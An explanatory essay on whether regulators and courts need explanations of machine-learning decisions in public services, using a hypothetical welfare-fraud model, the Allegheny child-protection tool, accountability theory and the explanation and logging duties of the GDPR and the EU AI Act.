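# Regulatory compliance and accountability as reasons for explaining machine-learning decisions in public services

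## What is decided by machine learning in public services, and what counts as an explanation

Public bodies in many countries use machine learning to help run their services. It affects which benefit claims officials re-examine, which families a child protection office visits and how doctors read scans. An explanation here is an account of how such a system works in general, or of why it gave a particular result. Those who oversee public services want explanations for two main reasons: to test whether a system meets the minimum standards for its use, such as a required level of accuracy or a ban on using ethnic origin, and to establish who is responsible when it makes an error. There are several quite different kinds of explanation, and whether one serves either purpose depends a good deal on its kind.

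A machine-learning model is a rule for turning data about a case into a score or a class. A computer derives the rule from past cases, instead of a person writing it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes the model from the AI system in its 2025 guidance on the risks of AI. The model is only the mathematical part of the system, which also includes the other software needed to run the model and make it available to users.

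Four examples show the range of uses. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a model that estimates how likely a request for an advance on a first benefit payment is to be fraudulent. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handle reports of suspected child neglect see a risk model's output before deciding whether to send an investigator. England launched a trial in November 2026 to test whether AI tools can improve the early detection of breast cancer in screening, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Some police departments use models to identify officers who seem most at risk of misconduct or unjustified force, so that they can offer them counselling, training or different duties, as Amarasinghe,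 Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) report in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*.

### From score to decision

A score leads to a decision only once someone has chosen a threshold and settled what happens on either side of it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how this works for the Allegheny tool, in use since August 2016, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build. The model draws on county records, including past child protection cases and dealings with the courts and jail, and produces a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the home. Staff see only the highest score. If it is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, the default becomes an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any decision not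 to investigate. If it is below 11 and no child is under 12, the system recommends against investigating, and staff may overrule that without approval. In all other cases, staff see the number and decide for themselves. The same model is therefore used with three different degrees of pressure on staff, which someone examining only the model would not see.

What the score predicts also matters. Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Removal is an action by the authorities, and although it may be a fair stand-in for harm, a child can be harmed without being removed.

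Lawyers attach great weight to whether a machine decides or only advises. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a consultation draft from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement. (The ICO was the UK's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new Information Commission took over its functions, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) from DCMS, the responsible ministry.) *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, describes the advisory arrangement, known as "human in the loop", as one in which a person considers the output together with other information and then acts.

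The line between making a decision and advising on one is not always clear in practice. DWP states that its model takes no automated decisions, because an employee reviews every request the model refers and approves or declines it. But DWP also mentions requests that it approves automatically, so software alone may approve a claimant's request, while a person makes any refusal that follows a referral. Staff may also give a model's advice little weight. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

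### A welfare office in figures

In this hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, of which 500 contain a serious error. It has the staff to investigate 1,000, so it sets the threshold at the point where the model flags that many. Of the 1,000 flagged applications, 300 contain a serious error.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
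| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged applications that are wrong, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of wrong applications that the model flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of sound applications that the model flags, here 700 of 9,500, or about 7.4%.

Seven in ten of the people under investigation made no serious error, but the model still does six times better than chance, since the office would expect to find only 50 of the errors if it picked 1,000 applications at random. Amarasinghe and colleagues use the same proportions in a hypothetical about lead hazards in homes, where 5% of all households have a problem and 30% of those the model picks do. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anybody would score 95%, while the welfare model scores 91%, classifying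 9,100 of 10,000 applications correctly.

A higher threshold would normally raise precision and lower recall, so the office would open fewer needless investigations but miss more errors. The office chooses the threshold, but its staffing often determines that choice. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a team of housing inspectors who could visit only around 300 buildings a month.

All of this is outcome testing, which means checking a system by its inputs, outputs and error rates without looking at how it reaches those outputs. But a real office that investigates only flagged cases never learns about the 200 errors it missed, so it cannot calculate its recall. DWP partly addresses this by adding a randomly chosen control group to the high-risk referrals. From that comparison, it reports that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

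### What an explanation can look like

Suppose the welfare model scores each application from 0 to 1 and flags any that score 0.20 or higher, and one applicant scores 0.41. (These details are invented too.) What explanation could the office give?

The welfare office could hand over documentation. EDPS recommends that this cover the type of model and the reasons for choosing it, the origin of the training data and why they suit the task, accuracy across different groups, possible biases and the measures against them, and the system's limits. The office's file would contain the 30%, the 60% and the 7.4%, preferably for each age group and nationality as well as overall. Published documentation can be much thinner. DWP's record gives the purpose of its model and its headline performance, but DWP withholds the architecture, the training data and even how often it uses the model, citing an exemption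 in the Freedom of Information Act. The model is a black box to outsiders because the department keeps it secret. People also use "black box" for a model too complex for anyone to follow, even its makers, and publishing such a model in full would not make it understandable.

The office could also use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how each input affects the output. EDPS gives the example of a house-price formula that starts from 100,000 and adds 50 for each square metre, 10,000 for each room and 30,000 times a score for the postal code. The welfare equivalent might be a points table that gives four points if declared income differs from the tax record, two for a change of address in the past three months and one for each earlier claim. Five or more points would lead to an investigation. An applicant with an income mismatch and a recent move would get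 six, and could check the sum on paper. If postcode were in the table, everyone would see it, and a regulator could ask whether it was a proxy for a characteristic that the model may not use, such as ethnic origin.

When a model is a black box because of its complexity, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method computes after the model has given its output. The common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result. LIME, one of the two best-known methods, alters the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes and fits a simple model around that single case. SHAP, the other, uses game theory to divide the score among the inputs. For the applicant at 0.41, where the average score is 0.05, it might give +0.25 for the income mismatch, +0.08 for the move, +0.05 for earlier claims and −0.02 for everything else, which add up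 to the difference of 0.36. For images, the explanation can be a picture. EDPS describes a heatmap of the parts of a chest X-ray that weighed most in a diagnosis of pneumonia. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does, and an explanation can sound sensible without being very faithful.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, rather than giving shares. For example, if the declared income had matched the tax record, the score would have been below 0.20 and the office would not have flagged the application. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that such an explanation helps people change their outcome only if they can act on it. They can reduce a debt, for instance, but not their age. A regulator, though, may be more interested in the counterfactuals that people can't act on. If the same applicant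 would not have been flagged had they been ten years younger, that is evidence that age, or something that tracks it, affects the model's score.

The last kind of explanation is a log of who did what. It records that the provider delivered a new version of the model in March, that a manager set the threshold at 0.20, and that an official opened the case, saw the score, asked for payslips and stopped the payment. The log explains the conduct of the people around the model, not the model itself. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook that summarises the ICO guidance of the same title, describes a similar "responsibility explanation", which covers who took part in developing, managing and running a system and whom to contact for a human review. DWP's procedure shows why the log has to extend beyond the official's own notes. The employee who reviews a request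 does not know that the model referred it, so she can explain why she declined it but not how it reached her.

Documentation is a global explanation because it describes how the model works across all cases. Feature attributions and counterfactuals, as used here, are local because they concern one output for one person. A points table is both, since the table is the whole model and the applicant's own sum explains her result. The distinction matters in practice because an accurate explanation of one flag is little help in understanding the other 999. Leslie and Briggs draw a slightly different distinction, between explanations that show an agency followed good practice in designing and using a system and explanations that clarify a particular result. Terminology also varies. EDPS uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for accounting for its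 decisions, while Amarasinghe and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

### Who asks, and what accountability means

A regulator, such as a data protection authority or an audit office, mostly wants to know whether a system meets its standards across all decisions. For that it needs a global explanation, error rates by group, and inputs that make sense to a person who knows the field but not the mathematics. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a senior police officer, who can judge "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data".

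A court is usually deciding a single dispute. It needs to know why a particular applicant lost her benefit and who made the decision, which calls for a local explanation and the log. If she argues that the rule itself is unlawful, the court will also need a global explanation. Courts are not on the list of users that Amarasinghe and colleagues based on their experience of more than a hundred projects. They list developers, who use explanations to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it; regulators and senior decision-makers, as one group; front-line staff; and affected individuals.

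The official who receives the flags is more immediately concerned with which of the 1,000 are among the 700 false alarms. An explanation might help her spot a flag that rests on something irrelevant. It might also help her decide what to do next, such as asking for payslips if the score was mostly due to the income figure, or for a tenancy agreement if it was mostly due to the change of address. Amarasinghe and colleagues caution that the factors a model relies on are not truly causal. The affected person wants to know, in everyday language, whether the office has its facts right, how to contest the decision and what she could change.

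These people do not all have the same relationship with the agency, and the standard account of accountability helps to explain how they differ. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, he writes, account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement.

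For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and a body other than the forum can impose them. Many audit offices, for example, can expose mismanagement but leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister. For the same reason, Bovens holds that transparency is not enough. If the welfare office publishes its documentation on a website but no particular body has the task of examining it, the office is not yet accountable to anyone.

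In the welfare office, the actor is the agency, one of its managers or the provider. The model cannot be the actor because it has no conduct to justify and cannot suffer consequences. Regulators and courts are forums in Bovens's sense, but the official who wants help with her 1,000 flags is not, because she is asking so she can do her job and may later have to account for how she used the answer. The applicant can ask questions and object, but she will generally need a court, an ombudsman or a regulator to take up her case if she wants the agency to face consequences.

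## Why testing compliance and assigning responsibility are thought to need explanations

Many people who write about AI and law believe that regulators and courts need explanations to test whether a model complies with their standards and to establish who should answer for the model's errors. These two claims rest on different premises, so a reader could accept one and reject the other.

### The argument from compliance

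A regulator can enforce a minimum standard only if it can tell whether a system meets it. Outcome testing can show whether a system meets standards about results, such as how often it is right. Other standards concern the grounds of a decision. They may require an agency to avoid using a certain characteristic or any proxy for it, consider only relevant factors, or rely on grounds that will hold for new cases as well as old ones. Because two models can produce the same test results on different grounds, the regulator needs an account of how a model reaches its outputs to check whether it meets these standards.

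In *AI and the Value of Explanations*, an undergraduate essay that draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, Robinson (2022) argues that sexist reasoning can make a decision unjustified even if the decision happens to be right. This is a common answer to the objection that the grounds for a decision do not matter if the results are good.

Suppose the welfare office has to meet three standards. It must keep precision above 25%, keep the false positive rates of home-born and foreign-born applicants within two percentage points of each other, and not use national origin, even by proxy. The 9,500 sound applications divide as follows.

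| | Home-born | Foreign-born | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound applications | 7,600 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| False flags among them | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Precision is 30%, so the model meets the minimum. The two false positive rates are equal, and the foreign-born group could have had 178 false flags instead of 140 before the gap reached two percentage points. An auditor could work this out in a spreadsheet without knowing anything about the model, if the office had checked enough unflagged applications to know which were sound.

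The model may still break the ban on national origin. Suppose it adds 0.10 to the score of anyone who proves their identity with a foreign passport. Of the 140 foreign-born applicants with false flags, 90 had used one and scored at least 0.20 but less than 0.30. Without the addition, they would have fallen below the threshold, leaving the group with 50 false flags, a rate of 2.6%. The rates are equal only because foreign-born applicants in this example have fewer earlier claims, which lowers their scores, and the addition for the passport offsets this. Comparing error rates would not reveal that these 90 people are under investigation because of where they come from.

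Conversely, a model that used only income mismatches might fail the comparison if foreign-born applicants more often had several employers, some of whom filed their tax returns late. Lawyers, more than statisticians, would then have to decide whether an income mismatch counts as a proxy.

A tester could learn more by changing inputs than by comparing error rates. She could take a real application, change the passport to a domestic one, run the model again and see the score fall by 0.10. In principle, this testing can reveal every input that affects a fixed model's output, because any such effect must show up for some combination of inputs. In practice, there are too many combinations to try. Forty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a trillion, so the tester has to know what the inputs are and which of them to suspect. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) write in *Accountable Algorithms* that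 computer scientists have found black-box evaluation to be the least powerful way of checking a system. A tester who sees only that an output has changed often cannot tell what caused the change or whether it matters.

Deleting the forbidden characteristic from the data does not keep bias out, because it can still enter through other attributes that correlate with that characteristic (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *FairZK*). Several inputs that look harmless can also reveal together what none of them reveals alone. So even with a points table, the regulator also needs data on how closely the inputs, singly and in combination, track national origin.

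Standards about new cases raise a slightly different problem, because a model can pass tests on past cases and still fail on new ones. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) mentions an image classifier that may mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. The welfare model might similarly have learned to associate one branch office with errors in applications, when the real cause was a badly worded form that the branch has since replaced. The model would still do well in a test on past applications, because those came in on the old form. Monitoring would eventually expose the mistake, but only after the welfare office had investigated people for no good reason. For this standard, an explanation mainly gives an earlier warning, since a regulator who knew that the branch counted heavily in the model's predictions could ask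 about it before then.

### The argument from responsibility

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a person can fairly be held responsible for an action only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had a suitable choice of alternatives. When a system makes an error, several people may each have controlled a different part of what led to it, and the error alone does not show who was at fault. A court or regulator that wants to hold the right person to account therefore needs to find out how the error arose.

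If the applicant who scored 0.41 submitted a sound application and an official stopped her payment anyway, at least five faults could have caused the mistake.

| Fault | What happened | Who had control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Her employer reported another person's wages under her name | The employer, or the tax authority that keeps the record | Her payslips and the tax record disagree |
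| Biased training data | Past investigators mostly checked people who had moved, and so found most errors among them | The provider, or the agency if it supplied the data | The history of the training data; error rates in a random sample |
| Coding error | The software compared her monthly income with an annual figure | The provider's developers | Payslips and tax record agree, but the model received a mismatch |
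| Badly set threshold | A manager carried over 0.20 from an older version of the model | The manager | The log of the decision; error rates at other thresholds |
| No check | The official stopped the payment without asking for payslips | The official, or whoever set her workload | The case log, with times |

A feature attribution would give +0.25 for the income mismatch whether the tax record was wrong or the software had misread a correct one, since the model received the same input in both cases. To tell which happened, an investigator has to trace the income figure from the payslip to the tax record and into the model, and see where it changes.

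A local explanation is more useful for establishing whether a fault affected this applicant's result. If the investigator corrects the income figure, reruns the model and gets a score below 0.20, the wrong figure was decisive. The change of address added only about 0.08 to her score. Without it she would have scored roughly 0.33 and still been flagged, so bias in the training data about people who move would not explain her flag on its own. Attributions are estimates, however, and rerunning the model is a safer check. The threshold matters to her case only if a defensible one would have been higher than 0.41.

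It is also possible that nobody made a mistake. Hers may be one of the false alarms the office expected, in which case whoever decided that seven in ten were acceptable should answer for it.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026; written around 2018) distinguishes two depths of explanation. An "attribute" explanation describes how a model used the inputs in a case, while a "model" explanation also covers how the model came out of its training data. In the paper's example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image led to the error and also what in the training data was responsible, since that may suggest where else the system will go wrong. Sheh and Monteath add that for compliance and for tracing faults it is vital to know whether an explanation comes from the decision process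 itself. An explanation produced by a separate method may fit the system's behaviour but have little to do with the fault.

Much of the evidence in the table has nothing to do with how the model works. Beaudouin and colleagues accordingly treat explanation as only one contributor to accountability, along with the ability to trace what led to a decision and to audit the system, both of which generally require logs. They also expect the detail needed to vary by inquiry. Investigators would probably require the source code and the training and test data after a serious accident or in a high-stakes lawsuit, but a general description is enough for most everyday purposes.

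### Many hands, the responsibility gap and misplaced blame

Responsibility is usually harder to assign than the table suggests, because faults combine. Suppose that the tax record was wrong and the official did not check it. Either an accurate record or a check by the official would have prevented the harm, so the official and whoever kept the record can each blame the other. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as systems become more complex.

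Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign because outsiders cannot discover who did what, and good records can solve this problem. It can also be hard to assign when everyone's part is known, because no single contribution was bad enough to deserve much blame. Better explanations do not help in that case, though the law can still hold the agency as a whole responsible for the result.

Matthias argues that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Normally, he writes, we hold the operator responsible as long as a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. The operating manual determines where the operator's responsibility begins, because it lets her predict what the machine will do and so control it. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, particularly if they keep learning in use, because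 neither party can then predict their behaviour. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to bear the responsibility.

Another of Matthias's examples, closer to public services, is a program that checks biopsies for lung cancer cells in places where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to avoid missing cancers, even though this causes more false alarms. Matthias thinks that a healthy patient diagnosed with cancer cannot justly blame the programmer if the program's limits were clear beforehand.

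The cancer program seems a weaker case for a responsibility gap than the lift. People chose to accept more false alarms and to use the program without a pathologist, and a regulator could ask them to justify both choices. The same goes for the welfare model, which does not change between versions and whose data, threshold and use all result from people's decisions. Kroll and colleagues similarly observe that choosing a system that is hard to interpret over one that people can interpret and govern is itself a design decision. Matthias partly anticipates this argument, allowing that society may knowingly adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, and that there may have been no safer system to choose.

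Where there is a gap in responsibility, an explanation closes it only if a lack of knowledge caused it. A report on why the lift stayed on another floor might help its owner prevent a repeat, but it would not change the fact that he lacked control at the time.

People can also be too quick to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and describes how a person who had only limited control over the system may absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the welfare office, this person would be the official who signed the letter. A log could protect her if it recorded that she had four minutes for each case and saw only a number. But an explanation could make things worse for her. If her screen had listed the income mismatch as the main factor, the agency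 could later argue that she knew what to check, even though she had no time to check it.

### The case against requiring explanations

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that American law requires much less than these arguments suggest. They concede that even an agency that disclosed everything about a model, including its source code and training data, would find it difficult to explain in plain words how the model reaches its results, but they think the courts would still allow its use. For decisions about individuals, the agency would have to state its goal, which means the outcome the model predicts and the mathematical function it optimises. It would also have to give the person the data it holds about her so that she can correct them, report how accurate the model is on test cases, and show that the software ran properly. Coglianese and Lehr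 compare this to penalising somebody for storing food at an unsafe temperature, where an official generally has to show only that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it correctly.

The thermometer comparison works well for the precision floor but badly for the ban on proxies. A thermometer measures what the rule is about, and anyone can check the reading with another thermometer. The welfare model estimates how closely a person resembles others who made errors, and it can do that on a forbidden basis. Coglianese and Lehr cite the Supreme Court's test of whether an agency based its decision on the relevant factors, but they apply it to the agency's choices in designing a model, not to the model's individual results. Those choices include the inputs, though, and an agency would struggle to defend its selection without saying what the inputs are and roughly how much they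 count.

Their reliance on test cases is also a problem. If past investigators mostly checked people who had moved, and the test cases come from the same files, a good test result will reproduce the bias instead of revealing it. The disclosures would help the applicant find a wrong record and might reveal a coding error, but they would be of little use against biased training data.

Other legal writers set a higher minimum that still falls short of full disclosure. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that governments should record what they want a model to achieve and how they deployed and validated it. Contractors should also give the agency enough information about how they developed the model. On this view, meaningful transparency will not usually require releasing secret source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's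 *Transparency's AI Problem* goes further and proposes transparency duties that would bind private vendors directly when they supply AI tools to government.

Kroll and colleagues raise a different objection, that disclosure may be both harmful and insufficient. Tax cheats who knew the warning signs could avoid them. A machine-learning system's source code reveals how the system learns but not the rule it learned. Someone who has read a published rule may also still wonder whether the agency applied it to her.

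Their solution uses two cryptographic tools to prove that an agency followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. The first, a commitment, is a short code that the agency computes from a file and publishes. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the agency cannot later substitute a different file. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement about secret data is true while keeping the data secret. For example, two millionaires could use such a proof to learn which of them is richer without either revealing how much they have.

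The welfare office would publish a commitment to its model before it received any applications. For each applicant, it would then add commitments to her data and to the result. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the sealed model, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed result. The applicant would know that the office used the same rule for everyone and did not write it with her in mind. If she went to court, the judge could order the office to reveal what it had sealed. Kroll and colleagues add that proofs can establish some facts about the rule itself, for instance that it uses only certain inputs or that a score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were different.

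Such proofs used to be very slow for large models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, to prove the fairness of a neural network with 62,000 parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Their own system did it for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The main measure they use is the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive result:

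|P(positive result | group 0) − P(positive result | group 1)|

The earlier method ran the model on many cases and proved each run. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a limit on this difference from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population. The main statistics are how far the two groups' averages differ on each input and how far individuals lie from their group's average. This approach is faster, and it avoids relying on a proof based on one dataset, which may not hold for other people.

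This is a strong answer to the suspicion that officials bend the rules, but it does not replace an explanation. Kroll and colleagues say that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule, and that software can match its specification perfectly when the specification is unlawful. A model that adds 0.10 for a foreign passport would add it for everyone with a foreign passport, and the proof of consistency would still succeed. A proof of equal treatment between groups would not settle the matter, for the same reason that comparing error rates did not. The office could try to prove that its model contains no proxy for national origin, but somebody would first have to define a proxy mathematically, which means examining the inputs and judging which are acceptable.

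The proof could also succeed despite all five faults in the applicant's case. The envelope would contain the wrong record, the biased model, the coding error or the badly set threshold, and the official's failure to check happens outside the software. The cryptography does assure investigators that nobody altered the evidence before they examined it. Agencies have to plan for this in advance, because Kroll and colleagues warn that these methods cannot fix a badly designed system afterwards.

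Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations from AI systems can do what reasons do in law. They identify four purposes of giving reasons. Reasons improve decisions, because someone who expects to justify herself takes more care. They also enable people to challenge decisions, show respect for the people involved as autonomous human beings, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. The prospect of a later explanation does not make a model more careful. The usual techniques produce something closer to a clue than an explanation, and most lay people would need an expert to interpret it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also question whether a machine can show respect.

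Finally, they think explanations are too effective at establishing authority. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and warn that large language models can give convincing explanations of wrong answers. An explanation might therefore persuade an applicant to accept a decision she should contest.

This is a persuasive objection to relying on the applicant to police the system. It has less force against explanations for regulators, because Wasserman Rozen and colleagues confine their argument to end users and acknowledge that specialists already use these techniques to find faults. They also concede that a duty to explain may affect the people around a model, such as its designers, although they expect the effect to be small. There is some reason to expect a larger effect, because a manager who knows that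 an auditor will ask why the threshold is 0.20 has the same motive to take care as any other official who must give reasons. The complaint that explanations are only clues applies to post-hoc methods, but hardly at all to a points table or a log.

### Which standards and faults need an explanation

Testing compliance with the precision floor and the limit on the gap in error rates requires reliable figures, including some from a random check of unflagged applications, but no explanation of the model. Direct use of national origin is also fairly easy to rule out, since a list of the inputs would reveal it.

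Proxies for national origin are much harder to test for, and here the argument from compliance holds. The regulator needs a global explanation that lists the inputs, the weight of each and the office's reason for using it, along with data on how closely the inputs correlate with national origin. An interpretable model gives the exact weights, whereas post-hoc methods can only estimate them and may mislead. The regulator needs much the same global explanation to apply a standard that allows only relevant considerations.

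Assigning responsibility depends more on records than on explanations of the model. The log is the main evidence about the threshold and the official who did not check. To trace a wrong record or a coding error, an investigator needs the applicant's data at each stage and a rerun with the correct figure, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation of her case. Only biased training data requires a global explanation, and the essential part of that explanation is the history of the data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise separates the ability to audit a system from the ability to explain it. It argues that documentation, traceable data and access to logs can make outside scrutiny possible even when a system is not inherently explainable, although it counts opacity among the serious obstacles to an audit. Feature attribution is not strictly necessary for tracing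 any of the five faults, but it can save time by suggesting where to look first.

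## What statutes and official rules require

Legislators have acted on both compliance and accountability as reasons for explanation, but in unequal detail. Their most exact lists cover the information that providers must keep on file for regulators. They usually describe the affected person's right in only one or two sentences, using an adjective such as "meaningful" instead of setting a standard.

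The official justification for the EU's AI rules is close to the argument from compliance. *AI Act*, the European Commission's web page introducing the law, says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to assess whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage, for example in an application for a public benefit.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, contains the older of the EU's two rights to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The duty applies at least to decisions covered by Article 22, meaning those based solely on automated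 processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them. Public agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law. The article guarantees the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision only when the decision is based on contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own "suitable measures", so a benefit claimant's protection depends on her country's legislation. A recital (part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble) also mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are. Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 requires a local explanation or only a global one, and the dispute has since reached the courts.

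These rights do more for accountability than for testing compliance. An applicant who learns that an income mismatch counted against her can produce her payslips or take the matter to a body that can impose consequences. She has no right to the data that would show whether foreign passports raise scores in general. The GDPR has two provisions for checking this. Data protection authorities can order an organisation to hand over any information they need, and an organisation must write an impact assessment before high-risk processing. Neither provision specifies what an account of a model should contain.

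The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, including Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22C does not list what the information must include, but people still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

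All of this applies only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If DWP's staff review counts as meaningful, Article 22C doesn't cover refusals. It covers only the requests that software approves alone, which few claimants will want to contest. Because the employee doesn't know about the model's referral, DWP may even find it easier to argue that her judgement is independent. Central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but the standard is government policy and allows exemptions.

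### The AI Act's file for regulators

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them, when a system is used by or for a public authority. The welfare model in the earlier example would very probably be high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only preparatory work, unless the system profiles people, as a model that scores applicants does.

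Providers that claim the exemption must still register their system in an EU database, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds there. The 2026 amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deleted that requirement, so regulators have less information for identifying wrongly exempted systems.

Article 11 and Annex IV come closest to a legal definition of a global explanation. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must write a technical file for national authorities and for the notified bodies that certify some products. The file must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. It must also cover the origin and selection of the training data, the accuracy for particular groups, the known limits and the tests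 for discriminatory effects, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

A good file on the welfare model would include the 30% precision and the error rates by group, and should reveal the foreign-passport input. But to find a proxy, a regulator also needs the exact weights and figures on how closely the inputs correlate with national origin, and Annex IV does not expressly require either.

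The national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, have access to the documentation and to the training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. The legislators evidently regarded inspecting source code as a last resort. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider assesses its own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the documentation unless something goes wrong.

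Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. A firm that sells scoring software to town councils could easily be small enough to qualify.

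Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the file. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or the deploying agency if necessary. Once the file exists, this should help an equality body that suspects that the welfare model uses a proxy.

To find proxies for ethnicity and test whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, someone generally has to know which applicants belong to that group, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. Another change, the new Article 4a, allows providers and deploying agencies to use it where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include strict access controls and later deletion. The article expressly creates no obligation for agencies to look for bias, although providers of high-risk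 systems will have to examine their data for bias under Article 10.

The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has a separate power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It would not cover an ordinary welfare model trained on one office's past cases.

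### Logs, instructions and the person in charge

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, to help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and let the deploying agency oversee its operation. This provision comes closest to the argument from responsibility, but it covers only part of what an investigator would want. The Act sets minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A welfare model's log could record the score and the time without recording whether the official asked for payslips. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an appeal may well take longer.

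Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the deploying agency to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limits and the measures for human oversight. They must describe system capabilities that help to explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act does not oblige a provider to supply feature attributions or any other specific kind of local explanation.

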